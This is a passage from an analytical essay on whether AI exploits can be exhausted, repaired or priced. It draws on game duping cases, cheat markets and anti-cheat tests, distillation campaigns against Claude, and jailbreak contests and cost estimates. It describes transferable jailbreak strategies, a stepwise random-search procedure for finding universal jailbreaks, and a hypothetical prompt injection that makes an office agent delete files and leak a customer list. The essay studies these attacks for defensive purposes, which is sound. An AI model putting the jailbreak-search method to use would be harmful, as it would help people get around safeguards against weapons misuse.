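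*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) covers a different contest, held in March and April 2026, in which 21 automated attackers faced 20 automated defenders. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, a post by one of the organisers, reports that grouping 1,433 winning attacks showed that many were the same move in a different setting. For example, an attack on an assistant that approves expenses could closely resemble one on an assistant that orders industrial supplies.

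There is no settled way to count these kinds. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the strategies in each attack and grouped the labels into nearly 1,000 clusters. They then had another model shorten the list, checked it by hand and ended with 27 strategies. The average attempt used four. A finer list could have had 500 strategies and a coarser one ten, so the count of 27 is weak evidence of how many separate weaknesses the models have. How similar two attacks look is also an unreliable guide to whether they exploit the same weakness.

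Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on other models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, succeeded on Opus. The researchers infer that attacks on the most resistant models exploit more basic weaknesses that many models share.

If they are right, training can remove whole kinds of exploit, because many methods that work on weaker models no longer work on Opus. The few that remain may be hard to remove. This evidence is only suggestive, because just 44 attacks came from the strongest model and contestants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another.

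### A count that would settle it

To find out whether new kinds of attack run out, researchers would have to keep one version of a model unchanged and let people attack it for much longer than a month. Before the contest began, they would have to set a rule for deciding when two attacks are of the same kind. They would record every attempt, including failures, and who made it. They could then plot the number of different kinds found, instead of the number of successes, against total effort.

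The researchers could use repairs to decide whether an attack is a new kind. After each discovery, they would train a separate copy of the model to resist that attack, then try later attacks on both the original and the repaired copy. An attack that still worked on the repaired copy would count as a new kind. This would be expensive. Some repairs might also stop unrelated attacks by making the model refuse too much, so the researchers would have to check that the repaired copy still answered ordinary requests.

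Before discoveries stopped, they could estimate how much remained unseen by counting the kinds that had appeared exactly once, a statistical method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed. If contestants have *n* successes, and f<sub>1</sub> kinds have appeared in only one success each, the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is about f<sub>1</sub>/*n*. With 1,000 successes and five kinds seen once, the chance is about 0.5%. With 300 kinds seen once, it is about 30%, and the search is still at an early stage.

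The estimate assumes that successes are independent, but they are not when one person submits the same idea 63 times. Counting each kind of exploit at most once per contestant would remove much of that problem, though copying between contestants would still make the supply look smaller than it is. The estimate also covers only people like the contestants, so the organisers would need to bring in new groups and see whether discoveries speed up again.

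A straight line on this graph would support the inevitability view, because contestants would be finding new kinds with no more effort at the end than at the beginning. If each tenfold increase in effort added about the same number of kinds, as with the 60 software faults, exploits would keep appearing but each new kind would take more effort to find, as the cost view holds. A line that flattened and stayed flat as new people joined would suggest that contestants had found nearly everything within their reach. Even then, the result would apply only to that version of the model, since its successor might have weaknesses of its own.

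## Can the damage be found and undone? Evidence from online game economies

A company that expects new exploits needs a way to repair the damage as well as the fault. Online game companies have had decades of practice, because their players own currency and goods that other players want. Most of their repairs have left some of the damage in place, even though all this wealth consists of entries in the company's own database, which ought to make forgeries easy to trace and reverse.

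Two kinds of exploit damage these economies. One is duping, in which players use a fault in the program to copy goods. In the other, the program works as written, but players find a way to earn far more from a reward than its designers intended. A company can look for copied goods by searching its records for items with no recorded source. That search will not catch players who game a reward, because everything they own came from a legitimate source.

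### Copied goods

In 1997, the year the fantasy game *Ultima Online* opened, a player named Tim Cotten watched two others celebrate copying a chest and its contents. They had done it by handing the chest over while crossing a spot where the game ran slowly. Cotten later joined the game's developers and set out to catch players who copied items. PC Gamer reports that he marked the rarest items in a way only the developers could see. After a few weeks, the team could tell from the marks which items were copies and who had them.

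Cotten wanted to delete every copy, but managers and customer service staff objected. Copies had spread so quickly that hundreds or thousands of players on each server had bought some with honestly earned gold. The staff feared that many of these buyers would quietly quit if their purchases vanished. They also asked how many copies a player would have to own to be banned. Cotten found this hard to answer because dupers made their money by selling to innocent people.

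The team went after the suppliers instead. It found several groups across multiple servers, not all working together, that filled houses with copied goods and sold them through automated shops. They then sold the gold from those shops for real money. The company banned them all just before each server reopened after maintenance, so they had no time to move their stock. The developers replaced dozens of the groups' houses with burning rubble and an effigy of a traitor, and senior managers told the team not to do it again. Honest buyers kept their copies, so some of the copied goods stayed in the game.

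CCP, the company behind the space game *EVE Online*, had a harder time noticing its dupers. *War makes thieves and peace hangs them* (CCP Lilith, 2009) presents the company's investigation. Players can own starbases, where reactors turn raw materials into more valuable ones. Every hour, the game checked that each reactor had received its materials, then moved the product into storage. To save computing time, the programmers skipped the check for any reactor with nothing connected to its input, because they assumed such a reactor could not be running. But if a player started a reactor normally and then disconnected its supply, the game still recorded it as producing and kept adding free goods to storage every hour.

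Players had reported something wrong with the reactors twice in late October 2005 and once in October 2007. CCP's staff treated each report as one customer's problem. They had few logs, and they closed one report because they could not reproduce the fault. A few groups of players kept the method secret and began using it on a large scale in late 2007 and early 2008. The extra goods did not stand out in the market figures because demand for these materials was also growing.

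Once CCP understood the fault in December 2008, it found the culprits quickly. Its staff searched the database for reactors that had no supply but were still recording output, and found 232 at 178 starbases belonging to seven player-run corporations. Each reactor made a fixed amount an hour and the database recorded when it had started, so they could calculate its total output. They estimated the profit from these reactors at 6.7 trillion ISK, the game's currency, and thought the total might be as high as 12 trillion including earlier reactors. Three of the corporations had made 88% of the 6.7 trillion.

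CCP destroyed the starbases, banned 134 accounts, and removed large amounts of currency, many of the game's biggest ships and more than 30 valuable blueprints. It could not fully undo a year of distorted prices. The price of a popular warship called the Deimos, for example, had gradually fallen to about 85 million ISK and returned to about 95 million after the news. Two of the corporations, including the one with the largest operation, had also sold their proceeds for real money, which CCP could not recover. Still, 6.7 trillion ISK was only about 0.7% of the year's market trade, and CCP concluded that the economy as a whole had never been in danger.

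Within hours of releasing an update on 7 May 2013, Blizzard discovered that players were duplicating gold in its fantasy game *Diablo III*. The update raised the amount of gold players could sell in one lot from 1 million to 10 million. Players who cancelled such a sale got back twice what they had put in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Diablo 3 Patch Exploit Brought NA Auction Houses Offline*. Game Developer's *Diablo III economy broken by an integer overflow bug* attributes this to a number that grew too large for the space the program had reserved for it. That fits production director John Hight's statement that only players with billions of gold could exploit the bug. By Hight's count in MCV's *Diablo III auction house fixed, illicit profits heading to charity*, 415 players did so for personal gain, and they duplicated trillions of gold.

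Blizzard closed its American auction houses the same day, suspended gold trading and audited every transaction since the update. When it reopened them on 10 May, it had removed about 85% of the copied gold, according to GameSpot's *Diablo III gold-multiplying bug profits to go to charity*, and was still looking for more. It banned some exploiters and restored the accounts of others to an earlier state.

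Exploiters had already sold some of the copied gold for dollars on *Diablo III*'s official player market. Blizzard ran that market, so it could refund buyers and give the exploiters' earnings, along with its own fees, to a children's charity. CCP and the makers of *Ultima Online* did not control the outside websites where dupers sold gold from their games.

### A reward that players could set for themselves

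In May 2012, CCP tried to encourage fighting in *EVE*'s faction warfare, a running conflict between the game's empires, by awarding loyalty points to players who destroyed enemy ships. Players could exchange these points for equipment in a special shop. The number of points depended on the value of the ship and its cargo. CCP's *The FW Exploit 2012* (2012) explains that the company took these values from its "Average Price", a rolling average of what players had recently paid for each item.

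Five players worked out how to profit by blowing up their own ships, and one of them published a long and boastful account in *Goons 4x4ing through the Sandbox* (Aryth, 2012). The game awarded one point for every 10,000 ISK of value destroyed. CCP apparently thought this ratio was low enough that players would lose money by destroying their own ships.

At first an ordinary bug helped the group by also paying points for cargo that survived the explosion, which they could collect and blow up again. A datacore, one of the items they used, had an official value of 317,000 ISK and should have earned about 32 points, but with the bug it eventually earned 63.5. A new one cost 25 points and 25,000 ISK from the shop. The group could turn each point into goods worth about 2,000 ISK, so the full cost was equivalent to 37.5 points, which left a profit of 26. After CCP fixed the bug, the same trade lost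 nearly six points each time.

The group therefore looked for a way to raise an item's official value:

1. They guessed that the Average Price covered all sales in the game over about three months.
2. To test this, they traded a nearly worthless item among themselves for billions of ISK. Players normally bought only five to ten of these in three months, so the group's own trades dominated the average. The official value soon reached a record high.
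3. They picked an unwanted item from the loyalty shop and repeatedly bought it at inflated prices in a remote part of the game.
4. Once the official value had risen, they loaded large numbers of the item onto a cargo ship. The ship belonged to one of their own characters, and another of their characters, enlisted on the opposing side, destroyed it.
5. The game paid them points for the inflated value. They used some of the points to get more of the item and others to get equipment that they could sell.

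A few sales can move the average a lot. In an invented example, players buy an item ten times in three months at 10,000 ISK each. A group then sells it back and forth between its own characters ten times at 10 million ISK each, so the money stays within the group. The average becomes (10 × 10,000 + 10 × 10,000,000) / 20, or about 5 million ISK. Each item the group destroys now earns about 500 points and costs 10,000 ISK to replace, so a point costs 20 ISK. Aryth says the group's actual cost was 81 ISK a point, when a point had been worth about 2,000 ISK.

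The five players said they had made 5 trillion ISK, Engadget reported, but a CCP employee told Prima Games that the company had not verified the figure. They also used their points to upgrade star systems for whichever side suited them, which cancelled out hours of fighting by other players who thought they were winning or losing on merit.

The group reported the exploit to CCP after using it for about two weeks. The company adjusted the manipulated prices by hand and opened an investigation, which CCP Navigator (2012) announced on 21 June in *Recent exploit discovered with Factional Warfare Loyalty Points*. CCP then changed how it calculated the values. To put all five players back where they had started, it seized their points and the goods they had bought with them, and promised to return the ISK they had invested once it had worked out each player's gain. They kept their accounts because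 they had come forward, but CCP told them they should have reported the exploit instead of using it for two weeks first.

This settlement covered the exploiters' profits but not other people's losses. Aryth boasts of selling thousands of implants, a type of equipment, so cheaply that their prices collapsed and rival traders lost heavily. CCP could identify five people who had gained too much, but to calculate what everyone else had lost, it would have had to reconstruct a month of normal trading. Some effects may have lasted much longer. In a blog post, NosyGamer (2025) describes a CCP developer who still blamed a faction warfare exploit for the game's failure to calculate some item values correctly, and identifies that exploit as this one.

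### What repair depended on

To find and reverse the damage, these companies used the identities of individual items, totals that should balance, transaction records, and the ability to restore an earlier state.

A balancing total works like a bank's accounts. An online game creates currency when it pays players for killing monsters, for example, and destroys currency when they buy from its own shops. For any period,

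currency at the end = currency at the start + currency created − currency destroyed

Suppose players hold 1,000 billion gold in the morning, the game pays out 40 billion during the day, and its shops take in 30 billion. Players should then hold 1,010 billion. If they hold 1,400 billion, some fault has created 390 billion. The total does not show who has the extra gold, so the company must trace transactions to find it. CCP's search for the faulty reactors used the same principle on a small scale, since a reactor that takes in nothing should produce nothing.

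No such check would have exposed the loyalty point exploit, because the game had issued every point according to its formula. The clearest sign was the number of points issued. CCP published a graph of loyalty points earned in 2012, which shows an enormous spike lasting about two weeks. A company can watch for spikes, but it then has to decide whether each one comes from cheating, a clever strategy or a popular new feature. CCP explicitly called this case an exploit because players could in effect print points.

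Restoring an earlier copy of the whole server (a rollback) removes every forged item, no matter who holds it, but also erases what honest players have done since. Tom's Hardware's *Diablo 3 Auction Houses Down At Least Another 24 Hours* reports that Blizzard decided against a full rollback of *Diablo III* partly for that reason and partly because it wanted to identify the dupers. Blizzard could manage without one because it had closed the market within hours, before most of the copied gold had spread far from the people who made it.

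The virtual pet website Neopets shows what can happen when a company neither acts quickly nor rolls back. *Stories From the Neopets Economy*, an essay by a long-time player, describes how a few users discovered in 2014 that they could copy items by sending the overloaded site many requests in quick succession. Some wanted to get rich without being noticed. Others copied items worth hundreds of millions of Neopoints, the site's currency, and sold them at absurdly low prices for fun, which made the exploit obvious to everyone. People then began publishing programs that automated it.

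The company took four days to fix the fault. It banned abusers, deleted the obvious copies and warned that anyone who exploited the glitch might lose their account. Copies that had passed through a few owners were hard to identify, and an appeal against a ban could take months, so honest players became afraid to buy expensive items. They avoided suspiciously low prices and sellers whose accounts seemed too new, and did not feel safe for several months. The price of one of the site's best weapons fell from over a billion Neopoints to about a quarter of that. The essay attributes this to surviving copies. That is plausible, but the essay also describes a later charity event that cut the price of another famous weapon by almost 90% without any cheating.

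The publicity multiplied the number of dupers, but it also forced the company to deal with a fault that a discreet group might have exploited for years, as the owners of *EVE*'s faulty reactors did.

### What an AI provider can trace and take back

Like a game company, a provider of a hosted model controls a central server and can keep detailed records. The table compares the means each has to repair damage. The comparison is an inference, since none of the accounts above is about AI.

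| Means of repair | Game company | AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of each item | Hidden marks can expose copies | Ordinary text has no serial number, and anyone can reword it |
| A total that should balance | Any excess is counterfeit | Usage should match payment, but no total reveals harmful answers |
| Transaction logs | Show where goods went | Show what a user received, but not what the user did with it |
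| Rollback | Restores the server or a single account | Restores some of an agent's changes, but nothing that a person has read |

The most important difference is that dangerous instructions are useful in the outside world, while copied gold is worthless outside the game except to people who can sell it to another player. The game company can also delete the gold wherever it is stored. An AI provider that finds a successful jailbreak in its logs can close the account, repair the filter and tell the authorities exactly what the user learned, but it can't delete the instructions from the user's notes.

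Acting on logs in time can still limit the harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals used Claude, Anthropic's model, in a campaign that copied more than 2,100 sets of account login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. In another, suspected Russian spies took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

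Of these two thefts, the token theft is easier to repair. A company that learns of stolen tokens can cancel them, much as a game company can delete copied gold, but a government cannot easily give 300,000 people new identities. Speed matters in both cases, and attackers have become fast. In one breach of a software company, the criminals took only hours to go from first access to bulk theft, about as long as Blizzard took to close its auction houses.

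Rollback has a closer equivalent when the damage comes from an AI agent's actions. Suppose a prompt injection makes an AI office assistant delete a folder, pay a false invoice and email a customer list to a stranger. The firm can restore the folder from a backup, although it may lose any changes colleagues have made since the backup. Its bank may recover the payment if the firm notices quickly. The firm cannot undo the leak of the customer list. Blizzard could reverse both the gold and the dollar sales because it ran both markets. But an agent often works across systems that belong to several companies, and no one company can undo everything.

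People who deploy agents can decide in advance how much of the damage will be reversible. An agent that edits files with a full version history can do much less lasting harm than one that can also send messages or money. This makes David C's advice to limit what a model can do more practical, because a firm need not restrict every action equally. It can let the agent work freely where there are good backups and require a person's approval for the rest.

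### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

AI providers have reported a form of abuse that is structured much like organised duping. It relies on distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. Developers regularly distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also distil another company's model by sending it a very large number of questions and training on the replies.

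Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

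Anthropic later accused a much larger company. In a letter to US senators, it said that operators linked to the technology group Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June through nearly 25,000 accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. By September, Anthropic was attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two periods overlap, so adding the figures could count some exchanges twice.

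Like the trades behind the loyalty point exploit, most of these requests would look harmless one at a time. Anthropic gives the example of a request for expert data analysis, suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In the February figures, accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which an enthusiastic programmer might also reach. The Alibaba traffic should have been easier to notice because it peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or over 800 per account if all of them were active that day.

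To link the accounts to particular companies, Anthropic used internet addresses, shared payment methods, matching patterns of activity and other data attached to the requests. It says it traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek. Game companies get similar evidence from transaction logs, and both are equally hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and cites the campaigns as a reason to limit exports of advanced chips to China.

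US security agencies have since endorsed the general claim. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the same four companies and two others, StepFun and Z.AI, of copying from several American developers since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The published counts cannot support so strong a claim, because the number of exchanges does not show how much they contributed to a finished model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about China's AI industry as a whole.

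DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made no official statement by the day after Anthropic's post, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026). When Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress.

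The Chinese Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller answer in July, after US officials threatened sanctions. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), it said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and had no legal basis. It pointed out that some Chinese models had appeared very soon after the American ones they supposedly copied, and said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. The complaint about evidence is partly fair while the logs remain private. The claim about US companies is a weaker defence, because Anthropic accepts distillation as a normal technique and objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms.

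If the accusations are right, these campaigns resemble the duping rings in *Ultima Online*. Both spread their work over many accounts and several services, and both mixed with honest customers, which made it risky to remove everything suspicious at once. But the *Ultima Online* developers could destroy the rings' stock because it was in houses on the company's own servers, whereas a distiller keeps the answers it has collected on its own computers, where the AI company can't delete them. Closing an account only prevents it from collecting more, and Anthropic says that a new account soon takes its place.

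The provider's best chance to limit the damage comes before the other company has finished training. Anthropic says it noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the resulting model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. The American agencies advise providers not only to close accounts but also to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the copied material is less useful. This would be like letting a duper leave with gold that later turns out to be fake. The agencies add that distillers already test the quality of the answers to detect such changes, and an honest customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why.

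## Does stronger defence raise the price of an exploit?

An AI provider cannot take back an answer once somebody has read it, so it has a strong reason to make attacks too expensive to attempt. According to the cost view, better defence can do this. Game cheats are a good test of this view because their sellers advertise prices and usually post a notice when a cheat stops working.

### What cheat sellers earn

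Collins and colleagues started with about 20 cheat-selling websites from Google searches, then used a web-traffic service to find similar ones until it returned no new sites. They left out small and outdated sites, as well as Chinese and Korean ones, partly because the law is different in those countries. That left 80 sites. On 21 of them, they also recorded the price of every cheat for 11 popular shooting games.

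The sellers do not publish their sales, so the researchers estimated revenue from traffic:

monthly revenue = average monthly price × monthly visits × share of visitors who buy

The revenue estimate assumes that 0.7% to 4% of visitors buy a cheat, a range for online shops in general. One of the sites, Lavi Cheats, had 153,429 visits a month and charged an average of $71.08 for 30 days. At those rates, it had about 1,070 to 6,140 customers and earned about $76,000 to $436,000 a month. The estimate for all 80 sites is $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year.

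The researchers compared their estimates with other evidence, most of which suggests that the low end is too low. Payment records from a court case show that a site called Veteran Cheats sold 5,848 cheats for the game *Destiny 2* in 19 months, while the researchers' method gives at most 3,699. An estimate in a case against one of China's top sellers put its income at $350,000 a month or more, towards the upper end of their range for the busiest sites. They found 1,681 customers online at once in the chat group of a site called Sky Cheats, which is within their estimate of 1,045 to 5,971. They compared the same range with the 1,188 active customers they counted in the chat group of a much smaller site, Cheat Army. But Cheat Army's own traffic of 31,100 visits implies 218 to 1,244 customers, so the count is close to the maximum.

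### Fourteen tests of anti-cheat

To measure the strength of each game's anti-cheat, Collins and colleagues ran 14 tests that imitate parts of a cheat. They altered the game's files, inserted harmless code into the running game in three ways, opened tools that cheat makers use, and loaded a driver with a known security hole into the kernel. They also checked whether the company bans accounts and records hardware serial numbers. They tried the attacks first in the game's menu and then during play, where they gave the anti-cheat two full matches to react.

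The researchers ranked the games by how many attacks the anti-cheat stopped and how severely it responded. *Valorant*, whose anti-cheat starts with the computer and keeps running when nobody is playing, came first. *Battlefield 1*, which relies on analysing play on the server, came last. *Overwatch 2* has no kernel driver but ranked above two games that have one, partly because it bans players for lighter offences and requires a new phone number for each account.

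The researchers then followed the status pages of nine cheat sites for 37 days. The table shows how much of that time the average cheat for each game was working.

| Game | Strength of anti-cheat | Average uptime | Cheats followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Valorant* | 1st | 50% | 17 |
| *Fortnite* | 2nd | 70% | 29 |
| *Battlefield 2042* | 3rd | 88% | 9 |
| *Rainbow Six Siege* | 4th | 83% | 16 |
| *The Finals* | 5th | 83% | 17 |
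| *Overwatch 2* | 6th | 74% | 10 |
| *Apex Legends* | 7th | 77% | 25 |
| *Call of Duty: Warzone* | 8th | 72% | 15 |
| *Counter-Strike 2* | Joint 9th | 86% | 11 |
| *Team Fortress 2* | Joint 9th | 100% | 1 |
| *Battlefield 1* | 11th | 98% | 3 |

Games with stronger anti-cheat tended to have more expensive cheats. The correlation between anti-cheat strength and the average price of a game's cheats was 0.948, on a scale from −1 (one falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no linear pattern) to 1 (both rise together in a straight line). Stronger anti-cheat also went with lower cheat uptime (−0.765). A game's number of players had almost no correlation with the price of its cheats (−0.101). Collins and colleagues conclude that strong anti-cheat makes cheats harder to develop, and that sellers pass the cost on to customers.

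### How far eleven games can support this

Eleven games is a small sample. The standard formula gives a 95% interval of 0.81 to 0.99 for the correlation between strength and price, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The interval for strength and uptime is much wider, from −0.94 to −0.31. The interval for popularity and price runs from −0.66 to 0.53, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. The games are also not fully independent, since several use the same anti-cheat product.

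The uptime result also depends heavily on the games at the top and bottom of the ranking. Among the six games ranked third to eighth, cheats generally worked more of the time where the anti-cheat was stronger, the opposite of the overall pattern.

When the researchers first used the prices of individual cheats, differences between sites obscured the pattern, so they averaged the prices for each game. Averaging was reasonable for their question, but it removes most of the variation that a buyer sees. Veteran Cheats alone charged from $22 to $254. The correlation of 0.948 between averages therefore doesn't mean that the strength of a game's defence predicts the price of a particular cheat nearly as well.

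The researchers also designed the strength scale themselves. They turned their ranking into numbers from 0.1 to 0.9, and another team could reasonably weight bans or kernel protection differently. They did not test server-side defences, such as programs that look for suspicious play, so they may have underrated *Battlefield 1* and *Counter-Strike 2*. Two of the smaller correlations also cannot both be right as printed. The number of cheats on sale has a reported correlation of −0.398 with price and 0.358 with strength. If price and strength have a correlation of 0.948, their correlations with a third quantity measured on the same games cannot differ that much. One of the signs is probably a misprint, which would not affect the main result.

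Even a reliable correlation between stronger anti-cheat and higher cheat prices would leave the cause uncertain. If a game's players care a lot about winning, its maker has a reason to build strong anti-cheat, and its cheaters have a reason to pay more. Popularity is a poor measure of how much players care, because a game can have many casual players. Changes within a single game are better evidence. When the makers of *The Finals* released a small update, half the cheats the researchers were following stopped working within a day. A few days later, a larger update that mentioned anti-cheat improvements disabled five cheats for two to seven days. Both updates interrupted the supply only briefly.

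On the cost view, good defence should make exploits expensive, rare and short-lived. This study supports "expensive" fairly well, "short-lived" in part and "rare" not at all. Cheats were on sale for every game, and the nine sites offered 17 for *Valorant* and only three for *Battlefield 1*. For every game except *Rainbow Six Siege*, at least one cheat worked throughout the 37 days, so a determined *Valorant* cheater could have switched to one that worked. Collins and colleagues did not measure how many people the price deterred.

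### Suing the sellers

Game companies can also try to raise sellers' costs in court, usually by arguing that a cheat is an unauthorised adaptation of the game and so infringes its copyright. Nintendo tried this in the early 1990s against the Game Genie, a device that altered its games, and lost. Blizzard sued Bossland, a German cheat seller, in both Germany and the United States. A German court sided with Bossland, but Bossland did not defend itself in the American case. The American judge awarded Blizzard $8 million, and Bossland then shut down.

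Bungie, the maker of *Destiny 2*, has sued several cheat sellers. It won $6.7 million from Lavi Cheats, and in 2023 it won against Veteran Cheats and a site called Ring-1. In a case against Aim Junkies, a different judge dismissed the copyright claim because Bungie had not shown that the cheat was an adaptation of its game.

By the estimates above, $6.7 million is between 15 months and seven years of Lavi Cheats' revenue. Even so, Collins and colleagues found that all the sites Bungie had sued were still in business. They conclude that lawsuits can affect supply for a while but cannot suppress cheats altogether. Their evidence is a little more favourable to Bungie, because only Ring-1 was still selling a cheat for *Destiny 2* and the others had moved on to other companies' games. That shift does little for the industry as a whole.

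### Hours of expert work

For AI models, the nearest equivalent of a cheat's price is the effort it takes to find a jailbreak. Davies's example of ten minutes rising to more than seven hours comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes the two tests, both on biological misuse. Against the first model, an expert only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public. Against the second, released six months later, the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak, which took about 40 times as long. The better defence made an attack harder to find, but the two attacks worked about equally well once they were ready.

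That evidence covers only two models and biological misuse, which is one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI still got past the defences of every system it tested, and basic, widely available attacks worked on some recent ones.

AISI also found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks from a public contest, which supports Davies's point that investment in defences matters more than a model's intelligence. Similarly, the price of a game cheat followed the strength of the game's defence much more closely than the game's popularity.

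### A price for each model

In July 2026, FAR.AI published estimates in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,500 attacks against four leading hosted models. They made 1,000 of these by combining known techniques at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The attacks asked for help in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 test requests in a field.

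| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The figures of $58 and $278 are simple averages, the total spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak has a different problem, because many of the 63 may be slight variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also calculated what it would cost a careful attacker to find the first one:

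1. The attacker picks an attack at random and tries it on eight requests. If it works on fewer than four, the attacker moves on to another.
2. If it passes, the attacker tests it on more requests, up to 103 in all, to be reasonably sure that it works at least 75% of the time.
3. The attacker stops at the first attack that passes both tests.

The expected cost is then

price per request × average requests per attack × average number of attacks tried × correction for near-duplicates

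Suppose each request costs 5 cents, one attack in ten passes the first test, and one in 50 passes both. The first test takes 8 requests and the second takes 95, so the attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per attack. Finding one attack that passes both tests takes an average of 50 attempts, which cost about $44 in total. If the successful attacks are so alike that the correction is 2, the cost doubles to about $88.

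Calculated this way, a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 in the four fields where random search found one, and one of Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581. The method also changes how the fields rank. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyberattacks as Grok's cheapest field, at $24, but in the more careful calculation they are the most expensive of the four, at $206.

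The $14,000 figure is a lower bound, based on the same rule of three as the earlier calculation about clean tests. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, then with 95% confidence at most about three in 1,000 do, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 to find one that works. Timm and colleagues estimate that this search would cost about $14,200 for every model and field where no attack succeeded. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro get the same figure for biological weapons. We therefore can't tell from the bound whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or how far either is ahead of the other two on biology.

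The prices depend on the researchers' choices. When they varied the number of requests in the first test from none to 30, the typical cost for Gemini ranged from $285 to $3,300. The order of the models never changed, so their ranking is more trustworthy than any single price.

These figures all exclude the cost of building the toolkit, the attacker's time, and any accounts the provider closes. They also exclude attacks that adapt to a model's refusals, which would make the search more effective. FAR.AI says its prices measure how hard an attack is to find, and warns that they are not necessarily what anyone would pay on a market. Cheat prices are market prices, so they reflect what customers will pay as well as what the seller spends. Better defence can raise both kinds of price, but $58 for a jailbreak and $71 for a month of cheating are not comparable.

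### What experience adds

About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were under 2% and 46%. The red-teamer wrote all 500 attacks without tailoring them to any one model, so an expert who focused on Grok or Gemini could probably do better.

Experience helped mainly by cutting out attempts that were unlikely to work. The expert succeeded most often in the same fields where random search did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the two models and five fields. Timm and colleagues infer that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than finding new kinds. A developer can therefore use cheap random tests to find out where an expert would get in. Both methods scored zero against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results don't show where those models are weak. Gleave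 estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break the best-defended models, which implies that they do have weaknesses.

The researchers graded replies on whether they were relevant, specific and complete, but not on whether they were accurate. A reply could therefore score well and still be useless to an attacker because it was wrong. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Gleave described conflicting evidence about whether jailbreaking makes models less accurate. In one experiment, it made a model up to 92% less accurate at mathematics, but more recent work found almost no loss in the newest models. Gleave advises developers not to count on jailbroken models being less capable.

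### Did the defence cause the higher price?

The biological results are a better test of whether stronger defence raises prices than the comparison of 11 games. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it broke both models cheaply in the other four fields. Each model faced the same attacks in every field, so the difference must come from extra work on biology or from the subject itself. Gleave thinks both matter. Developers started with biology, and safeguards take about a year to get right. Dangerous biology is also easier to separate from ordinary biology than dangerous chemistry is from ordinary chemistry, because the process for making a chemical weapon has much in common with legitimate industry.

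Comparing two versions of Grok helps separate these explanations. The expert's 500 attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the newer version was no better or was worse. The questions were equally hard to classify for both versions, so the nature of biology cannot explain the change. The cause was probably something the developer did between the two versions. This is a small result from one company, but it is close to the ideal experiment, in which a developer strengthens one defence and leaves the others alone.

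### Newer models

All four developers have since released newer models. Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November 2026, it was 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. The gap between the two companies remains, but these figures measure something different, so they do not show whether it has narrowed since July. A successful attempt need not be a universal jailbreak. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success on chemical weapons after about 49 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon.

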